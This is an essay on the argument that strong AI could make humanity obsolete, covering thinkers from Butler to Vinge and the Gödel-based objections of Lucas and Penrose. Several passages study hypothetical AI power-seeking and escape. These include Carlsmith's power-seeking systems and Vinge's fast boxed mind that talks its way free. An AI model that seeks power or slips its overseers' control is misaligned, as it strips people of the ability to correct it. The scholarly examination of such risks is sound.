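# Could strong AI make humanity obsolete? The argument, and the objection that people still think faster

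## What the argument and the objection claim

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that machines able to think as well as people could make humanity obsolete. They argue that once engineers build such a machine, better ones will follow, employers and armies will come to prefer machines, and people will lose their usefulness, then their power, and possibly their lives. A standing objection is that people still reason more soundly than machines, react faster to surprises and cope with a wider range of problems. Nobody can judge between the two without first defining "strong AI", "obsolete" and "fast", because each term has more than one meaning.

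### Strong AI and superintelligence

In forecasts, strong AI means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. VoegelinView's *AI and the Dehumanization of Man*, an essay hostile to the idea, uses the term this way and contrasts it with narrow AI, which does one thing very well, such as playing chess. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* also does, and warns that nobody can confidently predict when strong AI will arrive while nobody quite knows what "intelligence" means. Many researchers prefer the name artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can carry out any cognitive task a human can.

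Philosophers often mean something else. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gave the name "strong AI" to the claim that a computer with the right program "really is a mind", one that literally understands things. (His "weak AI" is different too: it means using computers as a tool for studying the mind, where other writers mean a machine with one narrow skill.)

The obsolescence argument uses "strong AI" in the forecasters' sense throughout, and this does not weaken it. In Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules so well that his answers pass for a native speaker's. Searle grants the performance and denies only the understanding, but employers and generals care about performance. A machine that plans a campaign better than any general wins the campaign whether or not it understands the word "tank". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and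 Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that a system can do catastrophic harm without being conscious or hostile.

Superintelligence is a higher standard than strong AI. The definition most often borrowed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts original scientific work, good sense and skill in dealing with people among those fields. The definition leaves open whether such an intellect would be conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are worse than a single brain at many others, such as holding a real-time conversation.

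### Three ways to be obsolete

Obsolescence can mean that nobody needs human work any more, that people no longer control their future, or that people no longer exist. Someone whose work no employer needs can still have power. A pensioner, for example, can live on her savings and vote.

Control depends on whether people can take back the decisions they hand over. Institutions routinely hand decisions to software, and Sienicki and Sienicki see an existential problem only where people permanently lose every realistic way of reversing the arrangement. People could be in that position and still be numerous, healthy and rich.

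Extinction is a much stronger claim. People live all over the planet, some of them depend little on modern infrastructure, and a disaster that killed billions could still leave survivors. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki add another bad outcome, in which civilisation collapses irreversibly but people survive, and they insist that evidence for any one of these outcomes is not evidence for the others.

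*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) instead distinguishes extinction, near-extinction (a drastically smaller population over thousands of years), loss of autonomy (people can no longer make meaningful choices) and mere loss of control (machines hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in private life). It counts only the last as humanity surviving. If machines governed permanently while people lived pleasant private lives, humanity would have survived by these definitions, but Sienicki and Sienicki's would class the same future as permanent disempowerment, an existential catastrophe. Any estimate of the chance of "doom" therefore depends on which definitions are used.

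### The argument in five premises

Writers differ over the details, but the case for obsolescence comes down to this:

1. Machines can match human thought.
2. Once they match it, they will exceed it in speed and in quality.
3. Competition will hand machines the work, including the fighting.
4. People whose work nobody needs lose power.
5. Loss of power can end in extinction.

Premise 1 is simply the claim that strong AI, in the forecasters' sense, is possible. Cappelen and colleagues give a familiar reason for premise 2. Once machines reach roughly human level, their owners can set them to work on AI research, and every gain in ability then speeds up further gains. That could produce exponential growth, but progress could also stall if each new gain is harder to find than the one before.

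The third premise describes a race in which everyone might prefer that all of them hold back, but each will still press ahead because holding back alone means losing. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane note that if Microsoft or Alphabet stopped developing AGI, OpenAI or Meta would go on, and that if the United States slowed down, China would continue. The same reasoning applies to how firms and states use the machines once they have them. A company that keeps slower, more expensive staff loses customers, and an army has a stronger incentive to replace slower soldiers because it may lose a war if it keeps them.

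Premise 4 is the step from uselessness to powerlessness. It needs its own mechanism, since the pensioner kept her vote. The proposed mechanism is that governments and firms look after people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so if that dependence ended, some of the care would end too, even if no machine seized power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is the best-known statement of this worry. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of it, summarises the feared result as a practically irreversible drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

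The Human Fragility Argument, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls it, supports the final premise. Most of the states that the Earth could be in would kill people. A system that was powerful enough to remake the planet, and that people could not stop, would therefore probably bring about one of those states unless somebody had worked to make it safe. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the number of deadly states matters only if the system selects more or less at random from all possible states, and a system that people designed and trained would not. Still, the argument may be enough to support the premise, which is only about what can happen.

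A better-known argument reaches a similar conclusion. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), starts with machines that outperform the best people at work that confers power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) tabulates his remaining steps: some capable systems with the wrong goals seek power, their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers all of humanity, and that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument involves machines with aims of their own, which the obsolescence argument does not need to reach premise 4, since people do the handing over.

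If each of the five premises is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is about 33% (0.8⁵). The probability for the first four, which end in loss of power, is about 41%. The 80% is only an illustration. This calculation understates the danger if the danger can also arise without one of the premises, and Cappelen and colleagues describe one way it could. Millions of machines no cleverer than people could be a threat because of their number if they were in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems. This would be possible even if machines could never exceed human thought.

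### What "faster" could mean

Premise 2 is that machines will be faster than people, and the objection is that people still think faster. The two claims often refer to different quantities.

*Signal speed* is how fast the parts of a brain or computer switch and pass signals. *Reaction time* is the delay between an event and the first response to it. *Time to solution* is the time between receiving a problem and reaching a correct answer.

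A pocket calculator's circuits switch far faster than a driver's nerve cells, and it can multiply two four-digit numbers almost at once, while the driver would need a pencil and about a minute. But the calculator has no camera and responds only to its keys. If it is on the passenger seat when a cyclist comes out from behind a van, only the driver can respond, by braking. Nor can the calculator judge whether a gap in the traffic is long enough for the car to pull out at a junction. It has no time to solution on that problem, because it will never produce an answer.

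Signal speed alone does not determine how quickly a brain or a machine solves a problem. Bostrom puts the average rate at a synapse, the junction where one nerve cell signals to another, at about 100 signals a second. A driver who makes a decision in half a second therefore has time for only about fifty signals in sequence. The brain can decide that quickly because something like a hundred billion nerve cells work at once. As a rough rule, the time to solve a problem is the number of steps that must follow one another multiplied by the time each step takes. A machine whose steps are a million times shorter than the brain's will still take ten times as long if its method needs ten million times as many sequential steps.

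Reaction time can mislead in the other direction, since a fast response may depend on slow thinking done beforehand. *Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's later book on the subject, gives the example of the American retailer Target. The chain can respond to a theft about as quickly as a person can stop somebody taking their chewing gum, because a member of staff is standing ready. But the firm may have spent months or years working out the procedures and incentives that put him there. The same would be true of the car at the junction if it had a sensor that made it brake for anything close in front. The car might then react sooner than the driver because engineers had done the thinking long before, but it would be no better at judging whether the van driver means to wave it through.

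### Which premise the objection denies

"The human brain is still ahead" covers several objections, and they land in different places.

The most ambitious version of the objection is that human thought isn't a matter of following rules, so no rule-following machine will match it, which contradicts premise 1. The VoegelinView essay argues this, citing Gödel's theorem (a result about the limits of formal proof) and people's ability to improvise in new situations. It concedes that if thinking were only rule-following, machines would probably be better and faster at it than people, so its case depends on the nature of thought rather than on speed. Searle's argument, which readers often place beside this one, is compatible with all five premises, because a machine could satisfy them all and understand nothing.

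Another version is that machines may match people task by task but will not exceed them overall. This disputes the "quality" half of premise 2. In one form, which Cappelen and colleagues trace to the philosopher David Chalmers, intelligence may be a bundle of separate capacities with no single total, in which case "more intelligent than a human" has no clear meaning. They also report Bostrom's answer, which is to imagine a being that has exactly a human's thoughts, only a trillion times faster. That answer relies heavily on speed, which is why the claim that people think faster deserves careful consideration.

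That claim contradicts the "speed" half of premise 2. It must be about reaction time or time to solution, since electronic circuits are far ahead in signal speed. Which measure matters depends on the job: reaction time for a driver or a soldier under fire, time to solution for a scientist or a general. If the claim holds, it also weakens premise 3 in those jobs, because speed would be no reason to replace a soldier with a slower machine. But it weakens premise 3 only partly, because firms and armies also compete on price, numbers and endurance, and a slower machine that costs little and can run continuously may still get the work.

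Someone who grants that people are slower than machines at everything could still give other replies to the obsolescence argument. People might ban the most powerful systems, which would block premise 3, though Cappelen and colleagues point out that the whole world would have to agree and the ban would have to last for thousands of years. Or people might build machines whose goals are compatible with human survival, or reliably catch and disable the ones whose goals are not. These last two possibilities bear on the last two premises.

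### Ahead today, or ahead for good

All five premises are about what can or will happen, so the claim that people are ahead today contradicts none of them. A father who outruns his six-year-old daughter can't tell from this who will be faster when she is twenty. He can be confident that he will still outrun a tortoise, because he knows why it is slow and that the reason won't go away. To answer the argument, the objection has to include a similarly lasting reason why people will stay ahead.

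*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises, sorted into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. It compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree on the present state of the technology but differ on how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The finding may not hold for everyday arguments, since the speakers were all guests on one podcast and software did the sorting, though two human coders checked a sample of thirty speakers. It does suggest that a new test score alone will change few of the experts' minds.

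VoegelinView's objection would be a lasting one, if it is sound, because no amount of engineering gets around a limit on what rules can do. Most of the other objections are more modest. Critics say that planning won't come from making language models bigger, or that developers will run short of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues, who are asking about the next few thousand years, reply that such obstacles may be better evidence about the coming decades than about the coming millennia. On that timescale, a human lead of thirty years would not refute the argument, though thirty years might be all that matters to someone choosing a career or a government planning its army.

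## Machines as humanity's successors: the case from 1863 to 1993

Writers predicted that machines would displace humanity long before anyone built an electronic computer. The earliest version of this prediction did not depend on machines already being able to think, let alone think quickly.

### Butler: machines evolve faster than animals

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper about the evolution of machines. *Darwin Among the Machines* compared the lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of the day, to show how far machines had come while animals and plants advanced slowly. Butler attributed the difference to human choice, which he thought did for machines what natural selection does for living things, but faster. An engineer who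 sees a fault can correct it in the next model without waiting for a useful variation to appear and spread, as a species must.

Butler's example of a leftover part was the knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe. It had once been broad and flat, so that a hot pipe could stand on a table without marking it, but had shrunk to a useless stub, like the remnant of a tail. He thought such parts were rarer in machines than in animals because human selection works faster than natural selection.

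Butler expected inventors to keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves until, over the ages, people became the inferior race and were to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people would live comfortably, because machines would need them to supply fuel, make repairs and build new machines. He also saw that machines would depend on people only until they could reproduce without help. Premise 4 rests on similar reasoning, that the powerful look after those they depend on, but applies it to governments and firms instead of machines.

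The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if readers find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. This doesn't follow, because people can depend on something without being ruled by it, as a city depends on its sewers. Butler's account of how machines might gain control is stronger. It could happen without anyone deciding on it, as long as each owner prefers a better machine to a worse one.

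Butler later recalled that this letter was the first part he wrote of *Erewhon or, Over the Range* (1872), his satirical novel about an imaginary country. In the novel, a professor persuades the country that machines will supplant people, and the inhabitants destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. The professor answers two objections that the letter had left open. The first is that machines are not conscious. He replies that a mollusc has little consciousness either, and that higher animals developed from lowly beginnings. The second is that machines can't reproduce without people. He replies that red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. A rival writer in the novel argues that machines are merely extra limbs, which make their owners stronger.

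Some reviewers took all this as a joke at Darwin's expense, but Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition. Either way, the argument has a large gap. The rapid improvement of steam engines was no evidence that an engine would ever think, and the mollusc shows only that thought can develop from almost nothing, not that it will develop in machines.

### Turing: machines that go on learning

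Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, proposed filling that gap by building a machine that learned from experience and educating it much as a teacher educates a child. He presented *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (Turing, 1951) to the '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing about the dangers of AI, quotes his conclusion that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. Turing named *Erewhon* as his model for the takeover.

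He gave two reasons, that the machines would not die and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Neither requires fast circuits. A machine that learned surgery at the pace of a medical student could eventually overtake every surgeon, because a surgeon retires after forty years and the hospital starts again with a beginner. The advantage is smaller than it looks, since surgeons also write textbooks and train their successors, but much skill is still lost when the person who has it retires.

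Turing offered no measurements and no date. He reassured intellectuals who feared for their jobs that they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

### Wiener: too fast to correct

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His argument does not depend on machines being cleverer than people. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody has put in, so people can always step in and change its course. Many people had dismissed Butler on that ground. Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts) and adjusted its own strategy by studying past games. After ten to twenty hours of study it could beat the man who had programmed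 it, though it was still clumsy at finishing off a won game.

The main argument is about time. Suppose a machine is doing something harmful, and the harm becomes irreversible after a time *D*. The operator needs some time to notice (*N*), some to understand what is wrong (*U*) and some to act (*A*). She can prevent the harm only if

*N* + *U* + *A* < *D*.

This condition doesn't depend on the machine's intelligence. If a trading program places a thousand orders a second and its supervisor takes thirty seconds to notice a problem and stop the program, the firm has placed 30,000 bad orders, even if the supervisor understands markets better than the program does. The machine doesn't have to be fast by ordinary standards either. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that ruins its owner because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

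Engineers can make the correction automatic as well, just as a fuse cuts off a dangerous current long before the householder could reach the switch. But somebody has to foresee the danger to design the fuse, and Wiener worried that people would foresee the wrong things. He thought armies might use learning machines to decide when to fire nuclear weapons. The designers could not train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. They would have to use war games, and if the scoring rules differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener therefore argued that before starting a machine they can't interrupt, people should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

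Wiener thought the human brain was far more efficient than any machine in "the higher areas of logic", because it can reorganise itself instead of relying on speed and accuracy. He expected it to keep a lead at some level for a long time, though that level might keep rising. Even though Wiener thought the danger was real, this concession is close to the standing objection. If he was right, a human lead in reasoning protects people only when they have time to use it.

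His argument does not show that humanity would become obsolete, because the trading firm can switch the program off and sue someone. Many such accidents would lead to a permanent loss of control only with premise 3, that competition will put fast machines in charge of things too important to interrupt.

### Good: machines that design machines

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied a reason why machines might pull away from people altogether. Muehlhauser traces the idea to a paper of 1959, but the version everybody cites is the one that Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965. According to the note on its origins that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, it grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. The reasoning has four steps:

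1. Suppose people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses anybody at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Steps 1 and 2 establish that the machine is a better designer than any person, but not how much better its designs will be than itself, or whether the gains will continue. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its successor scores 110. If every later gain is half the size of the one before (5 points, then 2.5, and so on), each machine is better than its designer, yet none reaches 120. If instead every generation is 10% better than the last, the fiftieth successor scores about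 11,700. Good's premises are compatible with both outcomes. He also needed to assume that design work does not run into steeply diminishing returns, but he didn't state this.

Good also needed an assumption about how long each generation of machines would take to produce. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, ten generations raise the score from 100 to about 259. That takes ten years if each generation takes a year. If the first takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, because the designs become harder to test or the factories harder to build, ten generations take 1,023 years. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, but his argument shows only that one is possible. Whether it happens depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, which researchers can measure.

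The argument also starts from a machine that already far surpasses everyone, and people have to build that first machine themselves. In the 1960s, Good thought machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, while people had "the advantage in imagination". He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

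Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Writers often quote the remark without that condition. Good was hopeful at the time, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By 1998 he had changed his mind, and suggested in autobiographical notes that "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. James Barrat reports this in his book *Our Final Invention*, from which Gizmodo published an extract.

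### Moravec: successors to welcome

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to Butler's evolutionary argument and drew the opposite lesson from it. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) predicted that machines would equal people by 2028, a date he based partly on an estimate of the brain's computing power.

Moravec's account of evolution is more detailed than Butler's. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes the human body as the product of about a billion bits of information in DNA, which evolution took some three billion years to select. Evolution then produced nervous systems that can learn. Learning is a faster kind of evolution, because an animal can change what it knows within its lifetime. People also pass on what they learn, and Moravec notes that printing greatly sped this up. Human beings therefore have two inheritances,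 genetic and cultural, and the cultural one changes far faster. For now culture depends on human brains to carry it, but it will no longer depend on people once machines can carry and extend it without help.

Moravec's argument improves on Butler's in one respect. It adds to the progress of machinery a case in which a faster process, cultural change, had already overtaken a slower one, genetic evolution. People learned to fly by building aircraft rather than by evolving wings. But culture did not replace genes in that case. People still carry them, and there are far more human genomes in the world than there were before printing. Culture has so far increased the number of people who carry it, so its past speed is weak evidence that it will continue without them.

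Moravec wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and insisted that this was not oblivion. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, written for a later book, he argued that each advance in robotics brings its makers and users wealth or a competitive advantage, so people keep making advances. The robots then displace people from essential roles, and might "rather quickly" displace them from existence. This alarmed him less than it did many others, because he thought of the machines as humanity's children. He recommended giving them every advantage and bowing out when people could no longer contribute. He was just as cheerful in an interview with the writer Charles Platt, who reports that Moravec thought the robots would love their makers and asked whether anybody really wants more millennia of the same human soap opera.

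### Vinge: a date

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. People still quote this forecast. He used "singularity" to mean the point beyond which existing ways of predicting the future stop working.

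Vinge took Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence and made it the latest stage in a history of accelerating thought. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such trials at much higher speeds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals. He thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

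Two practical arguments were newer. The first responded to Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, who had suggested confining superhuman machines and using their results only after inspection. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner is about thirty-two seconds for the masters, and a week for the masters gives the prisoner some 19,000 years to devise "helpful advice" that incidentally sets him free. Masters who refused all advice would be safe, but they would have had no reason to build the machine. Vinge also distinguished a mind that is merely fast, such as a dog's mind sped up, from one that is better in kind. The second argument is the race in premise 3, in which a country that forbids an advance in automation only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

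Vinge made his forecast in more than one form, and whether it came true depends on the form. In the body of the essay he expected superhuman intelligence itself to be created within thirty years, by March 2023. That did not happen. GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released that month, did well in many professional examinations but still made elementary mistakes in reasoning. Models have improved a great deal since. As of October 2026 the best outdo nearly everybody at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but no machine has been shown to surpass the best people in practically every field.

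But Vinge also gave a range: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." That range has four years left. In the essay's opening summary, Vinge predicted only the "technological means", so a defender could say that the necessary hardware existed by 2023 and only the right program was missing. Read that way, the forecast is almost impossible to test.

The predicted dates came largely from the trend in computer hardware, so they depended on how much hardware a mind needs. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others thought the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the smaller gap closes in about fifteen years and the larger one in about fifty. Most participants expected hardware to match the brain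 in ten to forty years. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, which would delay thinking machines until hardware was well past the brain's level.

Vinge described what would count against his forecast. If the singularity were impossible, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Processor clock speeds did level off at about that time, but mainly because faster chips ran too hot, and manufacturers kept raising total computing power by making chips do more things at once. Hardware progress therefore did not stall in the way he described. This neither refutes nor confirms his forecast, since powerful hardware could exist without a superhuman mind to run on it.

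### Speed, quality and evolution

The six authors rest their cases on different things and expect different kinds of obsolescence.

| Author | What the case rests on | What happens to people | A loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Evolution, with people doing the selecting | They lose control and live as domestic animals | Yes, though a comfortable one |
| Turing | Quality of thought, from learning that death does not interrupt | They lose control | He expressed no regret |
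| Wiener | Speed | They can no longer correct their machines in time | Yes |
| Good | Quality of thought, which improves itself | Machines leave them far behind | No in 1965, yes by 1998 |
| Moravec | Evolution, through culture | They give up their place, and perhaps die out | No |
| Vinge | Quality of thought, reached through speed | They lose control, and may die out | Mostly, though he also saw a hopeful version |

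The objection that people still think faster is strongest against Wiener, whose argument does not apply where an operator can notice, understand and act before the harm is done. It also weakens Vinge's story of the prisoner, which needs a machine that thinks faster than its guards. It does little to weaken Butler's or Moravec's case, because a slow machine will get faster if people keep improving it. It would count against Turing and Good only if the human lead had a permanent cause, such as a kind of reasoning that no machine can learn.

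No measurement will settle whether succession would be a loss. Butler and Moravec foresaw much the same future, in which people keep improving machines for their own benefit until the machines no longer need them. Butler's letter recommends smashing the machines, while Moravec recommends making way for them, because they disagree about whether the machines count as family. Vinge was torn, and thought the best outcome would be for people to become their own successors by joining their minds to computers. Most parents are glad that their children will outlive them, which makes Moravec's comparison of machines with children attractive. But parents do not expect their children to cause their deaths, and they usually hope that their children will share some of their values, whereas a firm that builds a warehouse robot is not trying to pass on anybody's values.

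## The case that human reasoning is beyond machines, and what chess showed: since 1950

Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a year before the talk in which he told people to expect machines to take control. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing then replied to nine objections to the idea that machines could think. Most of the later arguments that human reasoning is beyond machines grew out of those objections.

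### Heads in the sand

Turing called it the "heads in the sand" objection that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. He admitted that people seldom say this so openly, but he thought it affected nearly everyone who considered the question. He thought it affected intellectuals most, because they value thinking more highly than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't try to refute the objection, writing that consolation would be more appropriate and that perhaps people should look for it in the transmigration of souls.

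The argument fails because the dreadfulness of an outcome is no evidence that it won't happen. Aggarwal, Saxena and colleagues (2023), in *Can I Say, Now Machines Can Think?*, hold that the fear of being supplanted has since become reasonable, but a reasonable fear is no evidence for the hope. Wanting a belief to be true doesn't refute it either. A father who badly wants his daughter to be innocent may still have a good alibi for her. Likewise, anyone who wants to dismiss the other objections as wishful thinking has to show what is wrong with the reasons given for them.

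Several of them don't survive this. People told Turing that a machine would never be kind, learn from experience, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which had tiny memories and did one job each, much as English children conclude that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. (Turing had a weakness of his own. He thought the statistical evidence for telepathy overwhelming, and suggested playing the imitation game in a telepathy-proof room.)

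### Lucas and the sentence a machine can't prove

The mathematical objection is much more serious. It starts from a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed list of axioms with fixed rules for deriving further statements from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any consistent system that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved the sentence, it could also prove that it had done so, which would contradict the sentence. So a consistent system can't prove the sentence, and since the sentence states just that, it is true.

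The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that minds are not machines:

1. A machine works by fixed rules, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
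4. So that person can do something the machine can't, and her mind is not that machine.
5. The same goes for every machine. An engineer can add the missing sentence to the axioms, but this makes a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own.

Turing had anticipated this argument. He replied that nobody had proved human intellect free of similar limits, and that a person could enjoy such a "petty triumph" over only one machine at a time, while some other machine might be cleverer than the person. Lucas answered that anyone who claims the mind is a machine has to say which machine, and that he could refute the claim by finding one difference between the two, whichever was cleverer.

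The trouble is in step 3. Suppose neuroscientists hand a mathematician a program a billion lines long and tell her that it reproduces all her mathematical reasoning. She can work out that if the program is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but so can the program. To assert the sentence outright, she has to know that the program will never contradict itself, and since it reasons as she does, that she never will either. Gödel's second theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if she were a machine, she would get stuck in the same place. She might not even get that far. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports the philosopher Paul Benacerraf's objection that the program might be too complicated for anyone to write its Gödel sentence down. Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and computers,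 could help her.

Lucas thought people were entitled to assert their own consistency. He admitted that they contradict themselves, but said they treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them. An inconsistent formal system can prove any statement, he argued, whereas sane people don't believe every statement. He also argued that we have to assume we are consistent if we are to think at all. These arguments don't prove that people are consistent. Human reasoning could contain a contradiction that nobody has found, and having to assume something doesn't make it true. Lucas himself raised the example of intuitive set theory, which seemed sound until mathematicians found a contradiction in it.

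People also seem to have blind spots of the same sort. In 1962, C. H. Whiteley put to Lucas the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, yet nobody concludes that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind.

Even if Lucas were right, that would not weaken the obsolescence argument much. He called the question that the machine cannot answer "niggling", and he expected machines to outdo people in many other respects. He also allowed that a sufficiently complicated machine might begin to have a mind of its own, though he would then stop calling it a machine. The name would not matter to an employer choosing between that device and an accountant.

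### Penrose's improvement

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In a reply to nine critics of the second book, Penrose (1996) recalled that as a student he had been close to believing in strong AI, though the idea that some truths might lie beyond human reason disturbed him. A Cambridge lecture course persuaded him that Gödel had not shown this, and he was "enormously gratified". Penrose changed his mind because of a theorem, even if Turing might have suspected wishful thinking.

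His newer argument avoids the step that sank Lucas, because the mathematician no longer has to inspect a billion lines of code. She reasons like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof open to people, including her.
2. Those methods are sound, meaning that they prove only truths. So F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F together with the assumption in step 1. If the assumption is true, F′ is sound too.
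4. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But she has just worked out that it is true, using only her own methods and that assumption, which is all that F′ contains.
6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture her methods. The same reasoning rules out any other system.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thought this argument much better than Lucas's version and could see no immediate knockdown reply. He came to think the fault lies in step 2, where the mathematician takes it as certain that her methods are sound. To show this, he adapted a result by the logician Martin Löb. Take any thinker who can do arithmetic, knows what she believes, and is certain that she is consistent. Let *G* be the sentence "I do not believe *G*". She can reason that if she believed *G*, she would also believe that she believed it, which contradicts *G*, so she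 would be inconsistent. Since she is certain she is consistent, she concludes that she does not believe *G*. But that is *G* itself, so she now believes *G* and has contradicted herself.

That reasoning doesn't assume the mathematician is a computer, so it applies equally to a mind that isn't one. Her certainty about her own consistency is enough to produce the contradiction Penrose found, so the contradiction is no evidence that she isn't a machine. She may well be consistent, but she can't be unassailably certain of it.

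Penrose answered that his argument concerned only statements that a particular computation never stops, and *G* isn't one of those. This blocks Chalmers's contradiction as it stands. But the argument also has to talk about its own methods of proof, and Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that this requires notions of truth and provability that can apply to statements about truth and provability. He built a natural system with such notions, and in it Penrose's argument is invalid. In the same system, one can prove Gödel's more cautious conclusion that either no machine can capture the mind or there are mathematical questions that nobody could ever settle, but one can't prove or refute either half.

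Human mathematical insight may still be beyond machines, but nobody has shown this from Gödel's theorem, which is also the usual view among specialists. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen lists many logicians, starting with Gödel and Turing, who found the straightforward versions of the argument flawed. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further and denies that machines have the blind spot at all. It argues that Gödel's formula demands more than consistency requires, and that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a more suitable sense. This claim is new and depends on the proposed definition.

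Penrose was also talking about an ideal. When critics pointed out that mathematicians make mistakes, he replied that mistakes can be corrected and that he meant what people could prove in principle. He conceded that it might seem reasonable to think of actual mathematicians as computers that fall short of the ideal, but asked how mere computers could strive for it at all. Whether AI makes mathematicians obsolete depends on what they can do in practice, and AI models now solve research problems in mathematics, although nobody has found a way around Gödel's theorem.

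### Dreyfus on know-how

Another objection on Turing's list was that no book of rules could tell a person what to do in every situation. A rule might tell drivers to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but not what to do if a fault makes both appear together. Turing agreed that no set of rules could cover everything, but he denied that this made people different from machines. He distinguished "rules of conduct", which a person can consciously follow, from "laws of behaviour", such as the law that a man will squeak if you pinch him. A person could be governed entirely by laws of behaviour without following a rule book.

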